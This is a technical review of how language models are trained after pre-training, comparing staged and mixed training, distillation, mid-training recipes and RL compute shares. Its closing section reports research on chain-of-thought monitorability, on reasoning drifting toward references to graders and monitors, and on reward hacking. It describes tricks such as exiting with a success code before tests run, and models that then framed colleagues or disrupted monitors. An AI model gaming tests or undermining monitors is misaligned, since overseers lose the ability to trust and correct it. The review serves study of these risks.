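| Training after the base model | AIME 2024, one attempt | AIME 2025, one attempt | AIME 2024, eight attempts |
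|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 20.6% | 21.9% | 40.3% |
| SFT, then sentence prediction | 27.2% | 27.2% | 45.3% |
| SFT, then RL on maths answers | 27.6% | 27.7% | 49.8% |
| SFT, then both kinds of RL | 29.9% | 29.0% | 53.5% |

With one attempt per question, sentence prediction did nearly as well as RL on maths answers, which is impressive for a reward that needs no stored answers. But the text also included selected maths questions with answers. The model in the last row had the most training, and the paper has no baseline with equal computation, so that model's extra two points could come from training for longer.

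Despite their names, all these runs come after ordinary pre-training. Nemotron had already been trained on 19.8 trillion tokens before RLP, which used 250 million, about 1/80,000 as many. RLP also rewarded only one randomly chosen token per document. The experiments are therefore closer to mid-training with a reward, and they don't show whether a reward would help a model that can barely produce coherent text.

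### The reward hidden in cross-entropy

A developer can also change the reward in pre-training without asking the model to reason. Cross-entropy, the ordinary next-token loss, gives the correct token an implicit reward of one over its probability. Wu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Diversity or Precision?*, adjust this reward. If the model gives the correct token probability $\pi$, its reward becomes

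$$\left(\frac{1}{\pi}\right)^{(1-\pi)^{\beta}}.$$

Setting $\beta = 0$ gives ordinary cross-entropy. The researchers also tried $\beta = -0.25$, which increases the reward, and $\beta = 0.5$, which reduces it.

These changes are small. The size of the actual update is the reward multiplied by $\pi$. At $\pi = 0.5$, the update is 14% larger than in ordinary training with $\beta = -0.25$ and 18% smaller with $\beta = 0.5$. For very rare and very likely tokens, the update hardly changes. Suppose one word follows a passage half the time and fifty other words follow it 1% of the time each. Ordinary training settles at a probability of 50% for the common word, compared with about 53% with $\beta = -0.25$ and about 45% with $\beta = 0.5$. A second adjustment gives a small penalty to tokens outside the model's top 100, or a small bonus to wrong tokens inside it.

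Wu and colleagues trained models on 500 billion tokens of general text and 100 billion of mid-training text, then ran RL on maths with no SFT stage. They left long synthetic reasoning out of the data, which makes this a fairly clean test of direct RL. After RL, the version with the narrower distribution ($\beta = -0.25$) did better than the version with the wider one, although more varied outputs might be expected to help exploration. This held in both a 4-billion-parameter model and a sparse model with 10 billion parameters. During mid-training, the narrower version had also done better than training with ordinary cross-entropy on knowledge and reasoning tests.

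This can be consistent with the theory that RL depends on coverage, because variety among tokens is a poor measure of variety among correct solutions. If each token has a 0.1% chance of being nonsense that ruins the answer, only 37% of 1,000-token answers will contain no such token. Halving that chance raises the share to 61%. A narrower distribution can therefore produce more correct rollouts for RL to reward, as long as it keeps the useful alternatives.

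Dynamic Fine-Tuning (DFT) makes a much larger change of the same kind at the SFT stage. It sets the reward for the demonstrated token to 1, the value the formula above approaches as $\beta$ becomes very large. Setting $\beta = 0.5$ flattened the distribution, but DFT, which goes much further in the same direction, concentrates it on whatever is already common. The balance between precision and diversity therefore does not shift steadily with $\beta$, and a result at one setting is weak evidence about a distant one.

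### Expert solutions inside an RL batch

LUFFY and SRFT use demonstrations during RL. LUFFY puts a stronger model's correct solutions into the same group as rollouts from the model being trained, and SRFT applies a supervised loss and an RL loss in a single stage.

In GRPO, adding a correct expert solution to the group can help the model learn from questions it always fails. If the model fails all seven of its attempts at a question, every advantage is 0 and it learns nothing. With the expert solution added, the expert's advantage is 2.65 and each failure gets $-0.38$, so the model moves towards the expert and away from its own mistakes. The expert's advantage falls to 0.77 if four of the seven attempts succeed, and to 0 if all seven do. Imitation therefore fades on each question as the model learns to solve it, without needing a schedule.

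The expert's text is still off-policy, so the usual correction for a slightly outdated model does not fit it. Song and colleagues write that LUFFY adapts the RL objective to such data, while many other methods add a supervised loss whose coefficient needs tuning. They also see growing evidence that combining demonstrations with RL can improve learning and preserve earlier abilities. Comparisons with RL alone need care because the mixed methods also train on worked solutions. Bansal and colleagues tried simply averaging the updates, which improved pass@32 but reduced pass@1.

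### On-policy distillation

In *on-policy distillation*, a teacher supervises the student's own writing instead of supplying solutions to copy. One round has four steps:

1. The student writes a complete response to a prompt.
2. The teacher reads the response and computes the probability it would have given to each token, given the student's text up to that point.
3. Each token gets an advantage of $\log \pi_{\text{teacher}} - \log \pi_{\text{student}}$.
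4. A policy-gradient update raises the probability of tokens with positive advantages and lowers the others.

If a student gives tokens A, B and C probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, and a teacher gives them 0.1, 0.6 and 0.3, the advantage when the student writes A is $\log(0.1/0.6) = -1.79$. For B it is $+0.69$ and for C $+1.10$. GRPO would instead compute one advantage at the end of the response and apply it to every token. With per-token advantages, a wrong answer can still contain tokens that are more probable under the teacher than under the student, and the student learns from them.

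In the example, the average advantage over the student's choices is $-0.76$. It can never be positive, because it equals minus the KL divergence from the student to the teacher. The feedback therefore mostly penalizes the student's choices. The teacher also scores each token given what the student has already written, so after an early error it may give a high score to a sensible continuation of a wrong solution.

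*Distill Where You Fail* compares this method with GRPO and with a simple sum of the two losses. It also tests a selective method, which uses GRPO unless every rollout fails. On failed questions, it switches to distillation, weighted by how reliably the teacher solves the question and limited to tokens where the student is unsure or disagrees strongly with the teacher. It also adds SFT on the teacher's correct solutions. The table gives average scores in maths and code, in percent, for three students that had already been through instruction tuning:

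| Training | Qwen3-1.7B | Qwen3-4B | Qwen2.5-3B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 34.0 / 40.0 | 44.7 / 59.1 | 23.8 / 39.7 |
| On-policy distillation | 47.7 / 53.8 | 61.8 / 69.6 | 25.2 / 44.9 |
| GRPO | 51.6 / 60.0 | 64.9 / 71.6 | 27.4 / 51.9 |
| Sum of both losses | 51.4 / 64.5 | 63.4 / 79.0 | 27.8 / 61.5 |
| Selective method | 55.4 / 67.1 | 66.9 / 82.1 | 28.7 / 63.5 |

In code, the simple sum beat GRPO by 4 to 10 points for every student, so the researchers are right to call it ineffective only in maths. The selective method beat the simple sum in all six comparisons, by 0.9 to 4.0 points.

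Distillation alone always performed worse than GRPO, and the paper argues that the teacher's ability limits it. The combination can be understood as a division of labor in which the student learns from the reward on questions it sometimes answers correctly and from the teacher on questions it never does. This also merges SFT and RL question by question, since the same model may imitate the teacher on one question and explore on another in the same batch.

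### A mixed schedule on puzzles

Song and colleagues tested merging across a larger part of training. They trained a model with 124 million parameters on 20 billion tokens of general text and gave it logic puzzles about people on different floors of a tower. The mid-training corpus, about 510 million tokens of worked solutions, taught simple references such as "Ava's best friend" or "the person on the highest floor". RL then used combinations of references that never appeared in that corpus, such as "the best friend of the person on the highest floor".

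In staged training, the model trained first on all the general text, then on the worked solutions for one, two or four passes, and finally with RL. The mixed schedule added worked solutions to the last fifth of pre-training, where they made up 3% to 33% of the tokens, and added a few more to each batch of rollouts during RL. Both schedules used MaxRL with the same number of rollouts per update.

The best staged run solved 24.5% of puzzles with eight or nine people in one attempt, and 16.9% of puzzles with ten or eleven. The best mixed runs scored higher on both groups. They also did better on puzzles with twelve people, which appeared in neither the worked solutions nor RL.

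The mixed schedules did better partly because the researchers tried more of them. They compared the best of at least 25 mixed schedules with the best of six staged ones, using two RL seeds for each. A wider search is more likely to find a lucky run, and the staged results were erratic. At the higher learning rate, two passes through the solutions led to 24.5% after RL, while four passes led to 15.2%.

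The scores before RL are better evidence for the effect. The best staged model had learned the demonstrations better, solving 87% of puzzles with only familiar references in one attempt, while the most heavily mixed model solved 52%. But on the ten- and eleven-person puzzles, the mixed model found a solution within 16 attempts 2.3% of the time, compared with 0.4% for the staged model. RL also used 16 rollouts per question, so on puzzles like these the mixed model began with about six times as many groups containing a success that RL could learn from.

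Mixing uses extra computation, and the results were less one-sided when the researchers compared runs with equal total compute budgets. On the puzzle sizes used in RL, the mixed schedule had the best one-attempt accuracy at the smallest and the larger budgets, while staged training did best in between. On twelve-person puzzles, the mixed schedule led at almost every budget. The paper is inconsistent about success within 16 attempts. Its main text reports an advantage for staged training on the sizes used in RL, while its appendix shows the mixed schedule ahead at small and large budgets.

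### What the staged model forgot

The mixed and staged models differed most in how well they predicted ordinary text before RL. Pre-training alone gave a loss of 2.54, and every mixed model stayed between 2.537 and 2.540. The staged model with the best puzzle scores had a loss of 12.36, which is worse than the roughly 10.8 it would get by giving every token in its vocabulary the same probability. Even the gentlest staged setting raised the loss to 4.14. The average score on five general tests was 42.4% after pre-training alone, about 42% for the mixed models and at most 38.5% for the staged ones.

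This is a very harsh version of staged training because the mid-training phase contained only puzzles. Developers usually describe mid-training on a mixture that includes plenty of general text. The model might have forgotten far less if the stage had kept some ordinary text alongside the puzzles. Without that comparison, the experiment shows the danger of a narrow stage more clearly than the danger of stages in general.

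Adding general text during RL lowered the loss on such text in all eight comparisons, but the model usually solved fewer puzzles.

Song and colleagues also tested whether using a single loss mattered. With the same data, they calculated the RL and mid-training losses separately and added them with a fixed coefficient. The single loss scored best on the smallest and largest puzzles, but the separate losses often did better on those in between. So the benefits seem to come mainly from which data the model sees and when, and a developer could get many of them with two ordinary losses.

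### Mixing during RL on maths

The second experiment used a model with 760 million parameters and more realistic data. A mixed schedule during pre-training would have taken too much compute, so the model went through pre-training and mid-training in the usual order. The researchers then ran RL on about 12,000 maths questions while mixing in web text, code, maths and reasoning traces. The staged version trained on this extra text before RL. The percentages at the top of the table are the target shares of extra text in each RL batch.

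| Measure | Before RL | Staged | 0% | 0.5% | 2% | 5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maths, one attempt (%) | 12.2 | 24.2 | 24.8 | 24.3 | 24.0 | 23.9 |
| Maths, 32 attempts (%) | 57.7 | 68.6 | 68.9 | 68.3 | 69.6 | 69.7 |
| Coding, one attempt (%) | 16.5 | 20.6 | 20.3 | 16.5 | 15.4 | 15.9 |
| Science questions (SciQ, %) | 51.0 | 53.0 | 50.2 | 62.0 | 67.0 | 65.1 |
| General knowledge (MMLU, %) | 37.0 | 37.5 | 37.1 | 40.0 | 40.7 | 40.8 |
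| Change in loss on mid-training text | 0 | +0.05 | +0.07 | −0.09 | −0.13 | −0.15 |

The 0% column is the best baseline, because it used the same training program as the mixed runs, with rollouts from slightly older versions of the model. Mixing barely changed maths scores but raised SciQ by up to 17 points over the 0% run. This was well above the score before RL, so the model was learning new things from the extra text as well as keeping old ones. RL on maths alone had improved the coding score by nearly four points, but mixing removed that gain.

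A KL penalty is the usual way to keep a model from forgetting during RL. In the same set-up, the strongest penalty clearly reduced maths scores, and no penalty setting matched the mixed runs on maths, general knowledge and loss all at once. This makes sense, because a penalty can only keep the model near its old predictions, while training on more text can improve them.

The timing of the extra text also mattered. In one schedule, its share started at 2% and fell to zero halfway through RL, averaging 0.5%. Compared with a constant 0.5%, this schedule raised the coding score from 16.5% to 18.9%, improved the SciQ score slightly and left the maths score about the same. The choice of RL objective also mattered. In all six settings tested, MaxRL solved more maths problems within 32 attempts than REINFORCE, as MaxRL's derivation predicts, but REINFORCE retained more of the earlier training. For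 example, with a constant 0.5% of extra text, switching from MaxRL to REINFORCE lowered the 32-attempt maths score from 68.3% to 65.3% and raised the SciQ score from 62.0% to 73.9%.

### Learning the next task

The researchers then gave several of these maths models the same RL on programming problems, without any extra text. The mixed models started with lower coding scores than the staged model but overtook it:

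| Earlier maths training | HumanEval+, 1 / 16 attempts | MBPP+, 1 / 16 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Staged | 22.9% / 45.1% | 29.8% / 52.1% |
| Mixed, 0.5% | 23.7% / 43.9% | 30.3% / 52.9% |
| Mixed, 2% | 24.1% / 44.5% | 31.8% / 56.9% |
| Mixed, 5% | 25.0% / 47.0% | 32.7% / 58.5% |

HumanEval+ has only 164 problems, so a lead of two points is about three problems. The gains on the 378 problems of MBPP+ are more convincing, and they grow with the share of extra text. About a quarter of that text came from code sources, which may have prepared the models for programming even while their measured scores fell. The mixed models also ended with higher accuracy in a second trial, on questions in subjects such as physics and history, although the 5% model remained slightly behind the staged one with 64 attempts.

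### Order and boundaries

These trials suggest that a model need not finish one kind of training before another begins. RL was effective with demonstrations in the same batch, and worked solutions did no visible harm to pre-training even when they made up a third of its tokens.

The order of training is harder to give up. In the puzzle experiment, a model trained only on general text produced 65,536 answers to puzzles of the familiar kind, and none was correct. RL starting from that model would have had almost nothing to reward. All the experiments here therefore began with a lot of ordinary prediction and introduced rewards late. Removing the extra text halfway through RL gave a good result, which suggests that shifting gradually from prediction to rewards may work better than a constant mixture of the two.

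Song and colleagues found no schedule that was best on every measure, and they did not retune the learning rate for each mixture. They acknowledge that their models are small, that most runs used RL on one task at a time, and that adapting a finished model to a new task will still need a separate stage. Developers therefore have a practical reason to keep stages, since they can start many later runs from one base model and repeat a failed RL run without repeating pre-training. On present evidence, some training by imitation has to come before training on reward, but the sharp boundaries between stages are mostly a convenience and sometimes have large drawbacks.

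## What developers disclose about current training

Developers still train large models in separately named stages, but the data that once defined each stage has moved to other stages. They now put demonstrations into mid-training and use SFT to combine models that have already been through RL. For some recent models, they use more processor time on RL than on pre-training.

### Reasoning traces in mid-training

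Lambert (2026), in the December lecture *From Classical RL to Frontier LLMs*, lists mid-training and SFT together as the one stage between pre-training and RL. In Lambert's outline, mid-training combines the best web text with reasoning traces (long solutions written by models), SFT uses complete traces, and the two overlap strongly. Both use the next-token loss, so they differ mainly in their mixture of text.

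*Olmo 3* describes open models whose developers included instruction data and reasoning traces in 100 billion tokens of mid-training text to prepare the models for later stages. The Think models then went through supervised fine-tuning on more traces, preference training with DPO, and reinforcement learning, and improved at each stage.

Lambert is unsure whether a "true base model" with minimal chain-of-thought ability (writing out reasoning before an answer) still exists, publicly or inside companies. If none does, applying RL directly to a recent base model skips the SFT stage, but the model has already trained on the kind of data SFT would have used.

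### Several solutions per question

RRV and colleagues tested whether more varied solutions make later RL work better. They started from Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, which had already been through SFT, and about 7,100 school maths questions. The model solved each question using strategies from George Pólya's book *How to Solve It*, such as working backwards or splitting a problem into simpler ones. For each strategy, the researchers sampled 128 responses, discarded the wrong ones and had a reward model pick the response that followed the strategy best. They trained copies of the model on 1 to 64 solutions per question, then ran RL on each copy. These are average pass@64 scores on six harder maths tests:

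| Training before RL | Before RL | After RL |
|---|---|---|
| None | 46.3% | 44.2% |
| STaR | 46.3% | 45.7% |
| 16 strategies per question | 47.7% | 48.1% |
| 64 strategies per question | 48.2% | 47.6% |

Without the extra training, RL lowered pass@64, as in the earlier sharpening studies. With 16 strategies, the score rose slightly. RRV and colleagues suspect that 64 strategies worked less well because RL used only 16 rollouts per question, too few to cover them all.

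They explain the benefit mathematically. If the model gives a token probability $1-\epsilon$, one policy-gradient update changes that probability in proportion to a factor of about $\epsilon^2$. If $N$ tokens are equally likely, the factor is $\frac{1}{N}(1-\frac{1}{N})$. The factor is 0.0001 for a token at 99% and 0.25 for two tokens at 50% each. If a model has learned only one way to start a solution, a reward therefore hardly changes its probabilities at that point.

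Two further experiments support the result. A model trained on 16 solutions to each of 463 questions scored higher after RL than one trained on a single solution to each of 7,408 questions, though both training sets had 7,408 examples. But a model trained on varied solutions that all had wrong answers did worse on all six tests after RL than a model trained with RL alone.

### An open recipe for coding agents

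*Priming Base Models for Agentic Post-Training* (Singhal, Jennings and colleagues, October 2026) gives NVIDIA's mid-training recipe for coding agents, which have to read whole software projects, run commands and respond to the results. Singhal and colleagues note that other developers mention this stage in their reports but rarely explain how they built the data. GLM-5's developers, for example, disclose that mid-training used about 1.55 trillion tokens but don't give the recipe.

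About 65% of NVIDIA's mid-training mixture is ordinary software-engineering material, such as code repositories, proposed changes and build logs. Another 20% repeats pre-training text to limit forgetting, 5% is other long documents, and 10% is agent traces, which record a model's actions and the output of its tools. Both mid-training and SFT use agent traces, but the researchers save the best ones for SFT. They keep the share of traces in mid-training low because too much SFT-like data can reduce what a model later gains from RL.

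They trained the model only on the agent's own actions in these traces. When they also trained it to predict the tools' output, it later scored 27.5% instead of 37.8% on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software bugs.

To measure the effect of mid-training, they gave each version of a model the same SFT on 100 billion tokens, as many as Olmo 3 used for its whole mid-training stage. They relied on scores after SFT because tests of the base models did not predict them well. The results for Nemotron 3.5 Lightning, which has 30 billion parameters, were:

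| Mid-training before identical SFT | SWE-bench Verified | SWE-bench Multilingual |
|---|---|---|
| None | 59.7% | 55.9% |
| 100 billion tokens without agent traces | 60.5% | 57.1% |
| 100 billion tokens with agent traces | 63.5% | 59.6% |

The traces produced most of the gain despite their small share. With 500 billion tokens of mid-training, the lead on the multilingual test grew to seven points. On a model with 120 billion parameters, the score on DeepSWE, a set of long programming tasks, rose from 11.7% to 15.7%, but the score on SWE-bench Pro fell from 53.9% to 51.8%.

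Each figure comes from a single training run. Singhal and colleagues did not compare mid-training with using the same tokens for longer pre-training or SFT, so part of the gain over the model without mid-training may come from the extra training. The comparison between the two mixtures avoids this problem.

Singhal and colleagues also ran 20 updates of GRPO on two versions of the smaller model, one with mid-training and one without. The mid-trained version kept its lead of about two points on SWE-bench Verified, but neither version improved. They warn that 20 updates with a single random seed cannot show that mid-training increases what RL adds. The test used about 82,000 rollouts per model, compared with about 5.3 million for R1-Zero.

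### Specialists merged into one model

Lambert (2026), in *Pushing Frontiers in Open Language Model Post-Training*, a talk from November 2026, argues that the recipe after pre-training changed more in the past year than in the three years before. The new pattern is to train several specialist models and merge them:

1. SFT gives the base model a general foundation in reasoning.
2. Copies of this model go through further SFT and then RL, each in one domain, such as maths or coding.
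3. A single student model learns from all the specialists by on-policy distillation, in which they score the tokens of responses the student writes.

Lambert credits Xiaomi's MiMo-V2-Flash with introducing this method and reports that DeepSeek V4, Nemotron 3 Ultra and OpenAI's latest GPT models also use it. SFT comes before RL twice in this method, once for the shared model and once for each specialist, so none of these models would count as a case of direct RL.

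### Direct RL in a product

Microsoft AI's *MAI-Thinking-1* (June 2026) describes a recipe that starts with direct RL. The model has about a trillion parameters and uses 35 billion for each token. Microsoft pre-trained it on 30 trillion tokens of human-written text, filtering out AI-generated text where it could, then mid-trained it on another 3.55 trillion tokens, emphasising science, maths and code. RL then started from a checkpoint with "no prior exposure to reasoning traces".

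This base model may answer Lambert's doubt. Microsoft had trained it on books and academic papers, which contain many worked solutions, but not on the long traces that other developers now include. For the first RL run on science and maths, the researchers used the prompt template DeepSeek had written for R1-Zero.

The researchers selected questions by how often the model could already answer them. The model first tried each question 16 times, and the researchers dropped the question if fewer than 5% or more than 80% of the attempts succeeded. For each remaining question, they sampled 128 attempts in total and kept the question only if the success rate was between 10% and 80%. Direct RL still needed many updates to reach strong performance.

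Microsoft used SFT later, when an RL run collapsed or a better base model became available. It collected about a million of the RL model's solutions, fine-tuned a mid-trained checkpoint on them, and continued RL from there. This also let the researchers switch from a plain text prompt to a chat format.

The developers of MAI-Thinking-1 trained three specialists with RL so that teams could work in parallel: one for science and maths, one for coding and tool use, and one for helpfulness and safety. They merged them by ordinary SFT on the specialists' outputs, instead of on-policy distillation, and finished with a short round of RL. R1 also went through SFT before its last round of RL, using demonstrations that came largely from a model already trained with RL. MAI-Thinking-1 scored 94.5% on AIME 2026, two points above Ring's best result.

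Microsoft AI's tests of this SFT data seem to conflict with the results of RRV and colleagues. For a fixed number of tokens, Microsoft AI found that adding questions helped more than adding solutions per question. A likely reason for the difference is that RRV and colleagues made each solution follow a different strategy, while repeated samples from an RL-trained model may be nearly the same. Microsoft AI also found that including solutions with wrong answers did little harm, though its data still contained many correct solutions.

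The reports describe the place of SFT as follows:

| Model | Reasoning traces before RL | Place of SFT | Direct RL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo 3 Think | in mid-training and SFT | before DPO and RL | no |
| MiMo-V2-Flash, DeepSeek V4, Nemotron 3 Ultra (according to Lambert) | in SFT | before the specialists' RL | no |
| MAI-Thinking-1 | none before the first RL runs | between RL runs and to merge specialists | yes, at the start |

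Olmo 3's RL-Zero models and R1-Zero also came from direct RL. Anyone can download them, but they are research models. MAI-Thinking-1 was intended as a product, but according to Towards AI's *TAI #208*, it was in private preview in June 2026, without downloadable weights.

Most of these developers run SFT before RL, but that does not prove that RL needs SFT. A developer with access to a strong model can easily generate traces, and fine-tuning on them first avoids much of the long initial RL run. Microsoft chose not to copy other companies' models because it believes that copied abilities are harder to steer and less robust over long RL runs. Testing this belief would require running RL on two copies of the same base model, one of them first fine-tuned on another model's traces.

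### RL's share of compute

Lambert compares the GPU-hours that three developers spent on pre-training and RL. A GPU-hour is one graphics processor running for one hour.

| Model | Pre-training | RL | RL relative to pre-training |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 (January 2025) | 2.66 million | 0.14 million | about 5% |
| Beam (October 2026) | under 4.1 million | about 7.1 million | more than 1.7 times |
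| Inkling 2 Small (November 2026) | about 0.11 million, estimated | about 0.44 million | about 4 times, estimated |

Beam is a 501-billion-parameter open model from the US company Reflection AI. *Reflection's Beam aims to undercut Chinese open models with fewer tokens* (Marshall, 2026) reports that the company used intensive RL and is betting that customers will value a model that finishes tasks in fewer tokens. According to Lambert, the RL run used about 10,500 processors for four weeks and generated over 100 million rollouts, about 19 times as many as R1-Zero's.

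Inkling 2 Small has 594 billion parameters and uses 17 billion for each token. Thinking Machines Lab's *Introducing Inkling 2 Small* (2026) attributes the model's improvement to changes throughout training, including more efficient pre-training and "a large, unified RL run". The company reported that pre-training took under three days but not how many processors it used, so Lambert assumed about 1,500. If the company used 2,048, as it did for nine days of RL, then RL took a little over three times as much processor time as pre-training.

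Inkling 2 Small's ratio of 4 is high mostly because its pre-training was short. Its RL run took about three times as many GPU-hours as R1's, while its pre-training took about a twenty-fourth as many. This comparison is rough because the processors differ. The high ratio does not mean that the RL run was unusually large, since Beam's took about 16 times as many GPU-hours.

GPU-hours also overstate RL's share of the arithmetic. In pre-training, the processors work on every position of a text at once, because the whole text is already available. In RL, the model must generate each rollout one token at a time. For every new token, the processors fetch the model's weights from memory again, and they spend much of their time waiting for data instead of calculating. Sampling many rollouts together helps, but long rollouts take up a lot of memory, which limits how many can run at once.

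Agents add further delays while they run programs and tests. Lambert shows Microsoft AI's figures from one day of production training. The median rollout took 7 minutes for maths and science, and 93 minutes and 249 turns for software engineering. Some processors may also be running the models that grade the answers.

Microsoft AI reports that its pre-training ran at about 20% of the processors' theoretical speed. If Beam's pre-training ran at that rate and its RL averaged 8%, RL would have used about 70% as much arithmetic as pre-training, despite taking 1.7 times as many GPU-hours. The table gives no rate for either stage of Beam's training, so the 8% is only an illustration.

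Pre-training still takes up most of the training time for some recent models. The first 32-billion-parameter Olmo 3 Think model took about 47 days of pre-training, including mid-training, and about 9 days of SFT, DPO and RL combined, although its developers later extended the RL run.

The largest closed laboratories publish no comparable breakdown for their models. Lambert cites an estimate by the research firm SemiAnalysis for Anthropic and OpenAI combined. It has pre-training falling from 67% of their compute in early 2024 to 7% in late 2026, while RL and other post-training rise from 5% to 55%. The estimate covers all the compute the two companies use, including experiments and failed runs. A company that runs RL many times on one base model would therefore have a high share for RL even if each run were smaller than the pre-training run.

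## Evidence on readability, misbehaviour and oversight

A reward for correct answers does not score the reasoning that leads to them. R1-Zero mixed languages in its reasoning, and Tang and colleagues also found that plain direct RL often made reasoning hard to follow. This matters for safety because people and programs that monitor a model often check its chain of thought for signs of bad intent. If training on demonstrations keeps the reasoning readable and informative, skipping it makes the model harder to monitor, which accuracy scores don't measure.

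### Readable reasoning

One much-discussed measurement of unreadable reasoning has not held up. In *Reasoning Models Sometimes Output Illegible Chains of Thought* (2025), Jose had GPT-4o rate how hard DeepSeek-R1's reasoning was to read on 100 difficult science questions. In *r1 cot illegibility revisited*, the blogger nostalgebraist ran Jose's code again with a different company hosting the model:

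| Host | Average score (higher is less readable) | Scores of 7 or more | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Targon (Jose's run) | 4.31 | 20.3% | 36.6% |
| Novita (repeat) | 2.28 | 0% | 40.5% |

The first host probably set the model up badly, since 71% of its least readable responses ended in a wrong answer. Jose agreed that the original data do not support some of the paper's claims. *What counts as illegible reasoning?* also reports difficulty reproducing unreadable reasoning in open models and warns about relying on a language model as the judge.

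In *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, Emmons, Zimmermann and colleagues (2025) had Gemini 2.5 Pro grade the reasoning of five models on hard questions they had answered correctly. Readability ranged from 97.3% of the maximum for Qwen3 235B to 99.9% for Gemini 2.5 Flash. R1 scored 99.2%, losing some marks for switching to Chinese. These scores do not show how direct RL affects readability, because R1's training included demonstrations that DeepSeek had selected for readability. Neither Jose's test nor this one included R1-Zero.

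OpenAI's o3 is the clearest case of strange reasoning, with strings such as "disclaim disclaim synergy customizing illusions". Schoen, who has studied o3 at several points in its training, argues in the discussion of *the unintelligibility is ours* that the repetition came mostly from later safety training, which applied SFT directly to the reasoning text. Before that, RL had a milder effect, making words drift from their usual meanings. OpenAI's *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (Schoen and Nitishinskaya, 2026) gives the example of "watchers" and "scoreboard", which increasingly referred to whatever might be checking or grading the model.

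Schoen expects such drift whenever developers reward only outcomes, and suspects that companies whose models reason in clean English have trained them to do so. Other participants reply that most models, including R1-Zero, are much easier to read than o3, and that the reasoning text a model learns from before RL may set the style of its reasoning. Developers have not disclosed how they trained most of these models, so the examples cannot settle the dispute. If Schoen is right about o3, SFT can also make reasoning less readable.

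Developers can also reward readability. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026), which tests models in Greek, cites an earlier experiment on small models where rewarding only accuracy reduced language consistency to zero. Adding a reward for consistency restored it without lowering accuracy. In the Greek study, RL reduced formatting faults that remained after SFT. The share of responses without the requested answer line fell from 24% to 2.5%, and the share that leaked the answer into the reasoning fell from 3.5% to zero.

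### Reasoning that the answer depends on

A monitor can learn little from clear reasoning if the model would have given the same answer without it. Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues (2026), in *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning*, measured this by cutting the reasoning short at each token and making the model answer at once. Their score for the causal importance of reasoning is

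$$\text{CIR} = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{k=1}^{T} \text{JS}(p_k, p_T),$$

where $p_k$ is the probability of the model's final answer after $k$ of the $T$ reasoning tokens. JS, the Jensen–Shannon divergence, measures how far that probability is from its value after the full reasoning. If the model is as sure of its answer at the start as at the end, CIR is 0.

A second score, *sufficiency*, measures whether the reasoning is complete enough for someone else to follow. The researchers deleted the answer from the reasoning and gave the rest to GPT-4o-mini, once with the question and once without it. Sufficiency is the share of cases in which the model reached the same answer both times.

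When Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct was trained with RL on 40 kinds of puzzle and rewarded only for its answers, CIR fell on 19 kinds and sufficiency on 17. Both scores rose reliably only where accuracy improved by more than 50 points. On tasks where both scores ended low, a model trained to answer without reasoning did about as well, so the written reasoning contributed little.

Yu and colleagues then took eight tasks on which both scores were near zero and ran the same RL with and without SFT beforehand. The demonstrations were explanations by OpenAI's o3-mini with the final answers left out. These are approximate scores at the end of RL:

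| Demonstrations before RL | CIR | Sufficiency |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.05 | below 0.1 |
| 2 or 8 | 0.18 to 0.28 | 0.45 to 0.5 |
| 64 | 0.4 | 0.65 |
| 512 | 0.4 | 0.75 |

Accuracy also rose, from about 30% without SFT to between 50% and 63% with the larger sets of demonstrations. This is good evidence that a few dozen examples can change what RL does to a model's reasoning. The experiment did not test direct RL, because the starting model had already been instruction-tuned and the researchers had picked tasks on which RL alone did badly. Adding either score to the reward, without SFT, also usually improved both scores and left accuracy about the same. Neither score measures honesty, because reasoning can be clear and complete even when it leads to a lie.

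The content of the demonstrations also affects whether a model's answers follow from its written reasoning. In *How Reasoning Evolves from Post-Training Data*, Dionisopoulos, Majamaki and Ammanabrolu (2026) fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on chess and then applied RL. One version learned mainly from single best moves, and another mainly from lines of four to six moves that ended with an evaluation of the position. After RL, the two played about equally well, but the version trained on single moves often chose a move that didn't follow from its reasoning, while the other was mostly consistent. This is probably because the first version had learned to pick good moves without explaining them, so RL could reward the move regardless of the explanation. RL reduced the number of false statements about the board in both versions, although the reward did not measure them.

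### Imitation and reward as sources of risk

One argument for keeping demonstrations is that imitation keeps a model close to what people do, while a reward reinforces anything that passes the check. Suppose a model solves hard programming problems properly in 1% of its rollouts, and in another 1% it tricks the tests into reporting success. Both earn the same reward. But a proper solution usually fits one problem, while the trick works on all of them, so updates from different problems keep making the trick more likely. Earning a reward in a way the developer did not intend is called *reward hacking*.

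Human text is not a safe standard, because it includes lies, sabotage and cheating, and advice on how to do all three. Wang and colleagues found that base models refuse or comply with requests depending on the opening words of the response, in patterns that match different types of training text. A model can therefore learn both good and bad conduct before it receives any reward.

A KL penalty can also keep RL close to imitation, but only if the penalty is strong. With a coefficient of 0.02, 20 times R1-Zero's, a reward of 1 could still multiply the odds of a hack by $e^{50}$, so a penalty of that size cannot rule out a hack that the model already tries occasionally.

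### How far reward hacking spreads

In November 2025, Anthropic's *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (MacDiarmid and colleagues) reported that models which learned to cheat on coding tasks also misbehaved in unrelated tests. *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL* (Golechha, Black and Bloom, 2026), from the UK AI Security Institute, repeated the work with open models and found the same effect, though weaker and less consistent.

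Their Olmo 3 models went through three steps after ordinary pre-training and mid-training:

1. Next-token training on about 70,000 synthetic documents, such as invented news articles and blog posts, that describe three ways to cheat on coding tests. One is to end the program with a success code before the tests run.
2. SFT on 100,000 general instruction examples.
3. RL on programming problems so hard that a strong model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, solved only about 5% of them, with tests that all three tricks could fool.

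Anthropic's models also went through an SFT stage before RL, though it was smaller and used only coding transcripts from an earlier training run. Neither experiment therefore shows whether direct RL would make the problem better or worse.

Both Olmo models learned to cheat. Two GPT-OSS models, which OpenAI had already trained with its own methods, did not learn to cheat from the documents alone. The table shows how often each Olmo run then misbehaved:

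| Model and run | Average of six tests | Framing a colleague | Disrupting a monitor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo 7B, first | 12.8% | 65% | 4% |
| Olmo 7B, second | 10.0% | 39% | 10% |
| Olmo 32B, first | 6.3% | 25% | 9% |
| Olmo 32B, second | 5.7% | 15% | 15% |

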